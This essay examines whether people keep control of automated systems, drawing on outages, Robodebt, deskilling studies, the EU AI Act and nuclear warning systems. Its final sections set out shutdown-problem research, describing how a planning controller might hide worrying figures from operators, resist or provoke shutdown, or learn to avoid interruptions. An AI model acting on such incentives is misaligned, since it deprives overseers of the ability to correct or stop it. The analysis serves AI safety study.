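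Suppose the first copy picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and then gets stuck. The second copy installs plan 130 and begins deleting plans that are much older. The first copy then resumes and, relying on its outdated check, replaces plan 130 with plan 100. The second copy deletes plan 100 because it is so old. Each step follows the rules, but DynamoDB is left with no addresses. The plan numbers are invented, but the events happened in this order, at 11:48 pm Pacific time in AWS's Virginia region. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the copies could repair.

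Engineers identified the source of the trouble in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am. By then the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. EC2's management software had lost its regular contact with the physical servers. When it tried to renew contact with all of them, the first renewals expired before it could finish the rest, so it queued those servers again and fell further behind. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 am they began limiting the incoming work and restarting the software machine by machine, which cleared the backlog by 5:28.

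Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service because its network settings had not yet arrived. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am. The main disruption ended at 2:20 pm, 14 and a half hours after it began, though some customers' databases did not recover until the next morning.

Engineers had no time to intervene at first, because the deletion did its damage at once. After that, they had the authority and the means to intervene but had to work out how. AWS then disabled both DNS programs worldwide until it could correct them, so it evidently had another way to manage the addresses.

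### Officials who could have stopped the system

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and its failure had nothing to do with speed. Software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The average is A$500, so the software would infer that the student had hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits. If the student could not disprove this, the government would demand repayment.

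Most of the dates come from National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026):

- **2014** Legal advice within the government warns that averaging may not be consistent with social security law.
- **March 2015** A cabinet committee approves the scheme, on the basis of a proposal that mentions neither averaging nor the legal problem.
- **January 2017** After public criticism, the department running the scheme pauses it to make improvements.
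- **April 2017** The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, finds that the scheme meets legal requirements. It resumes.
- **September 2019** The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone is not a proper legal basis for a debt.
- **November 2019** The government announces that it will stop raising debts on this basis.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against about 526,000 people, at a cost of A$1.751 billion, according to the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023).

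All four conditions of a working override were present. Ministers and senior officials had the authority to stop the scheme, and the pause in 2017 showed that they had the means. They had years to act. As a fallback, they could check a person's actual payslips or leave the debt uncollected.

Deception explains part of the delay. The Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and that another misled the Ombudsman. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that a separate public inquiry, the Royal Commission, concluded that the Ombudsman's report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". In August 2018, outside lawyers gave one department advice that cast doubt on averaging, but it did not promptly share the advice with the department running the scheme, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised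 in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

Robodebt drew many public warnings. Criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, and tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. These rulings cancelled individual debts, but the method stayed in use.

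Two former students took the government to court with the help of legal aid lawyers. Progress in Political Economy reports that the government had demanded more than A$3,700 from Madeleine Masterton. Within a week of her application, it cut the debt to about A$600, and then to nothing, so the court had no reason to rule on the method. Deanna Amato's debt of just over A$3,200 fell to A$1.48 after she sued, but her case continued, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019.

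The four conditions are therefore necessary for human control but not sufficient, because the people who hold the override must also be willing to use it. The people who could stop Robodebt had reasons not to, and its victims could correct only their own cases. The remedies in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, published algorithms, and a body with the power to audit them.

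### How people regained control

| Case | Missing condition | What restored control | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Time | An automatic pause, then returning buyers | Minutes |
| Iberian blackout | Time | Manual restart, with power from France and Morocco | More than 15 hours |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Fallback and time | Regulators grounding the fleet | Over four months from the first crash |
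| Facebook | Means | Engineers entering the data centres | About 6 hours |
| AWS | Time | Engineers repairing the systems manually | About 14.5 hours |
| Robodebt | None of the four | Courts and legal advice | More than four years |

These recoveries are evidence against the autopilot scenario. People regained control even when their tools had failed, their procedures did not cover the fault, or their superiors had misled an investigator. The slowest system also took by far the longest to stop, so faster automation does not by itself make a loss of control last longer.

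However, every recovery drew on something outside the failed system. Spain could take power from France because the French grid was still running, but in a blackout across the whole continent, no neighbour could have supplied it. Airlines could ground the 737 MAX because they had other aircraft. Robodebt's victims needed lawyers and judges who did not work for the department pursuing them.

Wider automation could remove some of this help without anyone noticing. Suppose a cloud company replaced most of its repair engineers with AI agents that ran in its own data centres. The agents might handle ordinary faults faster and more cheaply. In an outage like Facebook's, they would be unreachable along with everything else, and the company would have few people left to send to the data centres. It could avoid this by running the agents elsewhere and keeping some engineers in practice, but it would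 be paying for staff who had little to do in a normal year.

Some of the remedies preserve the ability to recover. The European panel wants realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years, and telephones that work for 24 hours without public networks. But its recommendations are voluntary, so grid operators could adopt the automatic reactors and neglect the tests and training.

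These cases do not show how often people lose control of automated systems, because they came to public attention through failure. ENTSO-E's panel investigates only major incidents, and AWS promises a public report only after failures with broad and significant effects, according to its *Post-Event Summaries*. There was no inquiry into the many days when grids and data centres corrected their own faults, or into many near misses.

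The perfect record of recovery partly reflects the same selection. Investigators usually write their final report after a failure has ended, so a collection of such reports will rarely include a loss of control that never ended. Even six randomly chosen cases would be too few to rule out a serious risk of permanent failure. If 39% of such failures were permanent, the chance of six recoveries in a row would still be about 5% (0.61⁶).

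Calculating a real failure rate would require records of small incidents as well as large ones. According to WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), even the Iberian inquiry could not establish why some of the first generators disconnected, because data were missing. It would help if grid operators checked every unexpected generator disconnection, including those that customers never notice, as the panel recommended.

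## Can the people who hold a veto still use it?

A veto protects people only if the person who holds it can recognise a bad decision and is willing to refuse it. Robodebt's officials were unwilling, but inability may be the more common problem, because automation tends to weaken the skills and attention that a reviewer needs.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automating an industrial plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave people with the tasks they did not know how to automate. The operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

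Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, so an operator with years of experience may perform like a beginner. The operator also needs a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over in an emergency gets no such preparation, and probably needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

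Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

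Bainbridge's most serious objection applies to veto points. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which is too strong as a general rule because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A pilot doesn't need to calculate a route to see that it leads into a mountain. But if the only way to check a decision is to make it again, a reviewer who is worse than the computer at making it will usually be worse at checking it too.

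Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they almost never get to intervene. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

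### What pilots and doctors lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers took away different automated systems in turn and scored how well the pilots coped.

The pilots could still fly by hand. Without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they strayed off course only once in 48 attempts while approaching the airport area, though they made a few more speed and altitude errors.

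The pilots had much more trouble with the mental work. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in locating the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. None of the 16 said they ever practised this kind of navigation.

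The researchers also blocked the sensors that measure airspeed and disabled the warnings for that fault. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but 15 of them let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

The study doesn't prove that automation caused these weaknesses, because it had no comparison group and hadn't tested the same pilots earlier in their careers. The copilot was also told not to offer advice, and a real crew might have caught more of the mistakes. But the pattern is worrying for anyone who relies on a veto, because the pilots had kept the ability to carry out a manoeuvre better than the ability to work out which one they needed, and using a veto depends mostly on working out what is needed.

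Attention may explain part of the difference. The pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer navigated and 5% of the time when they had to navigate themselves. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Pilots who follow the computer's work closely might therefore keep their skills, but a correlation among 16 people isn't enough to show this.

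Medicine offers better evidence of deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse, because researchers have compared doctors' performance before and after they started using AI. Endoscopists inspect the bowel with a camera, and many now use software that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose results are reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one patient in 17 that they would previously have found. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers,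 suspected overreliance on AI, according to Fortune (2025).

The patients were not randomly assigned, so they may not have been alike, and the study covered only six months in one country. A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

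| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after giving up AI than before using it. Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may be temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

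Like the Polish doctors, an operator whose system suddenly fails has been using it until that moment. The Norwegian result is more reassuring about the following months, but it applies to individuals who stay in their jobs. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that an organisation doesn't automatically recover its abilities when it withdraws an AI system, because it may no longer employ enough people with the necessary skills.

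### Accepting wrong advice

Skilled reviewers can still fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

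| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group went wrong more often than not after a bad suggestion. The very experienced radiologists also gave a wrong rating to 17.7% of the mammograms for which they had received the right answer. A reviewer can therefore add errors as well as remove them, and reduces the total only if:

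machine's error rate × share of errors corrected > machine's success rate × share of correct answers spoiled

For the very experienced radiologists, the two shares are 0.455 and 0.177, so their review would improve on the machine's results only if the machine were wrong in more than 28% of cases. If it were wrong in 1% of cases, they would correct about 5 errors and introduce about 175 in every 1,000 mammograms.

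Real reviewers should do much better than this. The AI was fake, no patient was at risk, and the scale leaves room for disagreement. Suppose a reviewer corrected the same share of errors but spoiled only one correct answer in 1,000. The review would remove about 5 errors and add 1. Some errors also matter far more than others, so a reviewer who spoils many trivial decisions could still be worth having if they stop one disaster. But the formula shows that as a machine improves, its reviewers must overrule it more carefully, or they will add more errors than they remove.

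Reviewers can also miss problems because the machine did not flag them. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers who examined the same images with and without AI. For the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Training people and having the AI explain its recommendations have both had limited success. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

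The same problem arises with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI. A minister who signs whatever the civil service recommends may be no better a safeguard than one who defers to software in the same way.

People can also reject advice they should have taken. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little.

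By contrast, AI has clearly helped in screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure. Sánchez suggests that people work well with AI when they can check its output easily. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both results and answers part of Bainbridge's objection. Designers could make a veto more useful by having the machine break its conclusions into parts that a person can check separately.

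### Can a weak veto be worse than none?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can make bad systems look acceptable. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. If lawmakers assume they can, governments will feel safe adopting systems they should have rejected. These rules also shift blame. A court might buy flawed software to predict which defendants will reoffend, on the grounds that judges make the final decision. When the software goes wrong, the company that sold it and the officials who bought it can both blame the judge.

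Green's own research supports the first part of the argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen gave people case files of defendants awaiting trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. The score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made the decisions more racially unequal. Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

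One reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns poor forms of oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who really monitors a system and can intervene may protect people better than one who must approve every decision and does so mechanically. The performance of people who have to rush through hundreds of approvals is not a fair test of human judgement.

A veto also has purposes other than accuracy. It gives people harmed by a decision someone to appeal to, and lets an official make an exception for a reason the software doesn't take into account. If governments abolished weak vetoes without replacing them, they would lose these benefits and be no more accountable for the software.

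Organisations could also measure how well their reviewers catch errors. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners notice them. A welfare office could similarly add false debts to the cases its reviewers check. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if managers deliberately made it fail more often, but reviewers might mind less if they were told immediately after each test case that it was a test.

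These replies don't refute Green's main point, which is that a government shouldn't count a veto as a safeguard until it knows how often the people who hold it catch mistakes. That is a reason to test vetoes and to reject systems that depend on untested ones, but it hardly justifies running those systems without any review.

### A model of lost ability

Testing would show how capable reviewers are now, but organisations also need to know how much practice would keep them capable. The model of skill loss in *The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han, offers an answer. It describes human capability, H, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Capability changes according to this equation:

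rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning. People learn faster if they do more of the tasks themselves (1 − D) and if they already have some ability (H), but progress slows as they approach full competence (1 − H). The learning rate is α, and ε, set at 0.01, allows for relearning a skill from almost nothing. The second part represents forgetting, which occurs at a rate β and increases with delegation.

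In the full model, D also changes, because people delegate more when AI outperforms them and when others are delegating. A simpler version holds D fixed and leaves out ε. Capability then settles where learning and forgetting balance:

αH(1 − H)(1 − D) = βHD

Dividing both sides by H and rearranging gives:

H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)

Park, Kim and Han estimated α at 0.013 and β at 0.004 from school mathematics scores in 15 countries, so β/α is about 0.31.

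| Share of tasks delegated (D) | Delegated tasks per task practised, D/(1 − D) | Eventual capability (H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.765 | 3.25 | 0 |

Delegating the first half of the work reduces people's capability by less than a third, but delegating about another quarter reduces it to zero. With ε restored, capability at that point is about 0.10 instead of zero.

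The precise figures deserve little confidence. The paper's 95% range for α runs from 0.008 to 0.038, so if β stays at 0.004, capability could reach zero anywhere from 0.67 to 0.90. The paper's simulations use different values (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), which would put that point at 0.625.

The decline would also be slow. If the fitted rates are yearly, as the school data imply, people who started at full competence and delegated 70% of their tasks would still have a capability of about 0.79 after a century. The 0.28 in the table is the level they would reach many centuries later.

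Little evidence supports the model. The researchers also estimated forgetting rates for four areas, including aviation and endoscopy, but they used only one measured decline for each, and almost any curve can fit a single point. For aviation, they treated the 38% of pilots who failed a test as a 38% loss of ability over 20 years, but the share of pilots who fail doesn't measure how much ability they lost.

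The school scores cover more countries and years, but they run from 2003 to 2022, before pupils had chatbots. The model therefore uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. Scores could have fallen because of the pandemic or changes in the curriculum or population. The researchers acknowledge this and say the data support the estimated rates but not yet the predicted threshold.

The threshold comes from the assumption that people need existing ability to learn. If good teachers can instead train complete beginners, learning depends only on practice and on how much is left to learn, and the first term of the equation becomes α(1 − H)(1 − D). At D = 0.765, people would then keep half their capability instead of losing all of it, and there would be no threshold at any level of delegation below 1. Real professions probably fall between these two cases, depending on whether they still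 have teachers.

The paper also overstates how hard recovery would be. It gives a time of about 2,000 units for relearning a skill from zero to half competence without any AI, but its own equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as ability returns.

In the model's best-known result, a simulation with highly capable AI, making people do 20% of tasks without AI raised their eventual capability from 0.159 to 0.305, where 1 is full competence. The paper correctly says this preserves 92% more capability, but it is wrong to say this preserves the majority of it, because people would still have less than a third of full competence. To keep slightly more than half, they had to do 40% of tasks without AI.

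Regular practice is still sensible, as Bainbridge recommended, but it matters more for some skills than for others. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people can safely lose some speed at mental arithmetic because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models could weaken critical reasoning and judgement more generally, the abilities people need to tell whether a model is right.

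### The veto in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of the most detailed attempts to make human oversight a legal duty. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. According to the summary in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

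This is stricter than older rules that only require a person to take part in a decision. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation in 2026, a company also can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer who can't in practice overturn the result.

The law therefore accepts much of Green's diagnosis, but it doesn't specify how good oversight has to be. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* notes that a threshold is hard to set when nobody has defined "safe enough". Telling reviewers to stay aware of automation bias is unlikely to achieve much by itself, given how the doctors with AI training performed. Regulators could instead require companies to report what share of planted errors their reviewers catch.

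*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a proposal that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. A company can provide the first two through better software. The last two depend more on whether the company thanks or replaces an overseer who delays a profitable decision.

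Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. By then, companies will have had more than three years since the Act became law to make AI part of their routine work, and some may have few people left who remember how to do it without AI. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

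### The veto in nuclear war

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer at the early-warning centre, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

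Petrov's job was to pass on warnings, and he held no formal veto. His superiors might have dismissed this warning themselves, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But he had a second source of information and a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, both of which the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment lacked. He was also willing to contradict the machine when, as he later said, he was only about half sure. He was an engineer by training, and he thought colleagues with a purely military education might have reported an attack.

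The Soviet Union was meanwhile developing Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. It went into service in 1985. As Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, later described it, the leadership would activate Perimeter during a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while the system checked whether it could still communicate with the military command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

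Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, leaving the final decision to people. However, the officers would have found their veto extremely hard to use. They would have had orders to launch if the system's conditions were met, no information except from its own sensors, and no contact with anyone who could tell them more.

Yarynich nevertheless argued that Perimeter made war by mistake less likely, because leaders who were sure their country could retaliate after an attack would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the sensors never mistaking some other disaster for a nuclear attack while communications were down. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in operation.

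Several nuclear powers have since promised to keep people in control. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By the end of 2025, Russia had made no comparable pledge. That December, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, although the United States and Russia voted against it.

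None of these promises gives other countries a way to check the software. They also differ in scope. The American pledge of 2022 covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out, whereas the statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision itself. The difference matters because the machine that failed in 1983 was used to inform people. A president with ten minutes to respond to a confident but mistaken AI assessment would formally have a veto, but would be in much the same position as a radiologist looking at a wrong suggestion, with far less time.

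### When waiting for a person is the danger

In some situations, a machine should act without waiting for human approval. Fighter pilots can faint during a tight turn, or become so absorbed in a target that they fly into the ground. Older systems sounded a warning to pull up, but an unconscious pilot couldn't respond. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. About a second and a half before a crash would become unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

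In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona, and the aircraft dived towards the ground at supersonic speed. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at the student to recover. An automatic system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student woke up and took over. The system's makers credit it with saving more than ten pilots, most of whom would probably have died if it had needed their approval.

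The system also leaves pilots much of their control. They can override it or switch it off, and because it acts only at the last moment, they fly the plane themselves the rest of the time and stay in practice. Its designers ranked avoiding a crash below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. By contrast, MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly interfered with its pilots because of one faulty sensor.

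Whether a process should wait for a person depends largely on what happens if nobody answers. An F-16 in a dive will crash if the pilot doesn't respond, so the machine has to act first and let the pilot overrule it. Keeping a missile in its silo for another ten minutes doesn't harm the country that owns it, unless an attack is on the way. A welfare office that waits a week for someone to check a debt loses almost nothing.

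## Would an automated controller let itself be switched off?

A veto is no use if the machine can work around it. A thermostat can't work around its off switch, because it has no model of the switch and no way to influence the person who uses it. Thornley (2024) makes the same point in *The shutdown problem* about MuZero, a game-playing program, arguing that whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. That may not be true of a controller that plans ahead, predicts what its operators will do and can affect their decisions.

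### Why a goal can be a reason to keep running

Suppose a city gives planning software the goal of keeping its reservoirs as full as possible for a year. The software predicts the results of many plans and picks the one with the highest score. If it also predicts what its operators will do, plans in which they switch it off in March will tend to score badly, because the software can't fill reservoirs after that. A plan that leaves worrying figures out of the February report might score better, because the operators would have less reason to switch the software off.

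Staying on is useful for almost any task. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which will fail if someone switches it off on the way. A machine can make this calculation without a fear of death or the "will" that Samuel said machines don't possess.

Whether a machine would resist being switched off depends on its other goals. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that not every capable AI must resist intervention. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that a machine may have several goals, and that one of them, such as respecting people's wishes, could outweigh the advantage of staying on. Theorists have therefore looked for goals that reliably remove the incentive to resist.

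### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed making the machine uncertain about its goal. Their machine aims to do what is best for a person but has only a rough estimate of what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person approve it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 0.8 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.2 chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, they will approve the good action and block the bad one, so deferring to them is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average and the machine does best by leaving the switch alone.

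Now suppose the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Then:

value of deferring = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This exceeds 4 only if e is below one third. Above that, the machine does better by acting without asking. The two kinds of error can also occur at different rates. If the person made them as often as the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who overturned 17.7% of right answers and failed to correct 54.5% of wrong ones, deferring would be worth 4.4, slightly more than acting without asking.

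The more confident the machine is, the less human error it takes to make deferring a bad choice.

| Machine's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by letting a person decide whether to switch it off, even if that person never makes mistakes, and it loses if the person ever does. This holds even if the machine is wrong about the action's value, because it chooses according to its own estimate.

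Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of machine beliefs and human errors.

A machine that is unsure about everything will rarely propose anything useful, so more uncertainty is not always better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. They also argue that not every machine should defer to every person. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

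### What the game takes for granted

The result assumes that the machine is already trying to do what is best for people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a machine a difficult open problem in itself, and proposes a method meant to work with any goal.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) grants the assumption but still finds two ways deference can fail. First, the machine may not value learning what people want. The proof treats the person's answer as free information, which always helps an agent that maximises its average result and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. But exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and designers might want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case. Either way, the machine can sometimes do better by its own standards if it avoids information that might mislead it.

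The other is that people's answers may not reflect their preferences. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable answer is worth 40.5. If Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel even after hearing her refuse.

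Rob can be right to ignore an unreliable answer, as the car is right to ignore the toddler, but only if Rob's initial estimate was sensible. The off-switch game was attractive because the machine would accept correction, so designers wouldn't have to describe human preferences correctly in advance. If people sometimes give misleading answers, designers have to get the machine's starting beliefs right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier.

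Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already doubted in *Corrigibility* (2015) that uncertainty would be enough. They imagine a machine told to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans. If it were unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, it would try to find out. But it would still resist being turned off by programmers who didn't want people drugged at all, because it would have no doubt that satisfaction was the right goal.

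### Making a machine indifferent to the button

Soares and colleagues call a machine *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, including attempts to change its goals. They set five requirements for a machine with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, not try to stop people from pressing it, not try to get it pressed, make sure that any machines it builds also obey, and otherwise do its job.

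Rewarding a controller for shutting down can give it a reason to prevent or provoke a shutdown, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose it expects to score 100 points by continuing its work. If it gets 20 points for shutting down on request, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If it gets 500, it gains by frightening them into pressing it, perhaps by doing something harmful. A reward of 100 removes both incentives, but only until the score it expects from continuing changes.

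Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) explored a way round this. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the reward changes continually so that shutting down is always worth exactly what the machine would have expected from carrying on. They prove that such a machine shuts down when told to and won't give up any reward to change the chance that someone presses the button.

They also prove that the machine won't use any resources to keep the button working. If it writes software for a fleet of cranes, it won't spend any time making them respond to a shutdown command, because its score doesn't drop if they fail to respond. This is a serious flaw in an infrastructure controller, which would probably work through many smaller systems.

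The adjustment can also give the machine a reason to cause its own shutdown when things go badly. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, an average of 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the score the machine would have expected from carrying on, which it receives if it is shut down, becomes 10. It therefore receives 10 whichever way the coin lands.

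Even a machine willing to obey a shutdown order needs a definition of shutting down. Soares and colleagues ask what it should do if the order arrives while it is constructing a building. Halting the heavy equipment at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the work safely might keep parts of the system running for days.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward score can satisfy all five requirements across a class of problems in which the machine can also tamper with its own reward. The proof doesn't rule out designs that keep several scores separate.

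Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest making shutdown the machine's final goal. If it escaped human control, it would then switch itself off rather than harm people. The main objection is that it might manipulate people into switching it off, a risk they think is manageable. The idea suits a laboratory experiment better than a power grid, where an unexpected shutdown could itself be disastrous.

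### Learning from interruptions

A machine might also accidentally learn to avoid interruptions. Suppose a warehouse robot earns points for each box it delivers, and staff stop it whenever it goes out in the rain. If it rates routes by the points it earned on them, it will underrate outdoor routes and may stop using them even in dry weather.

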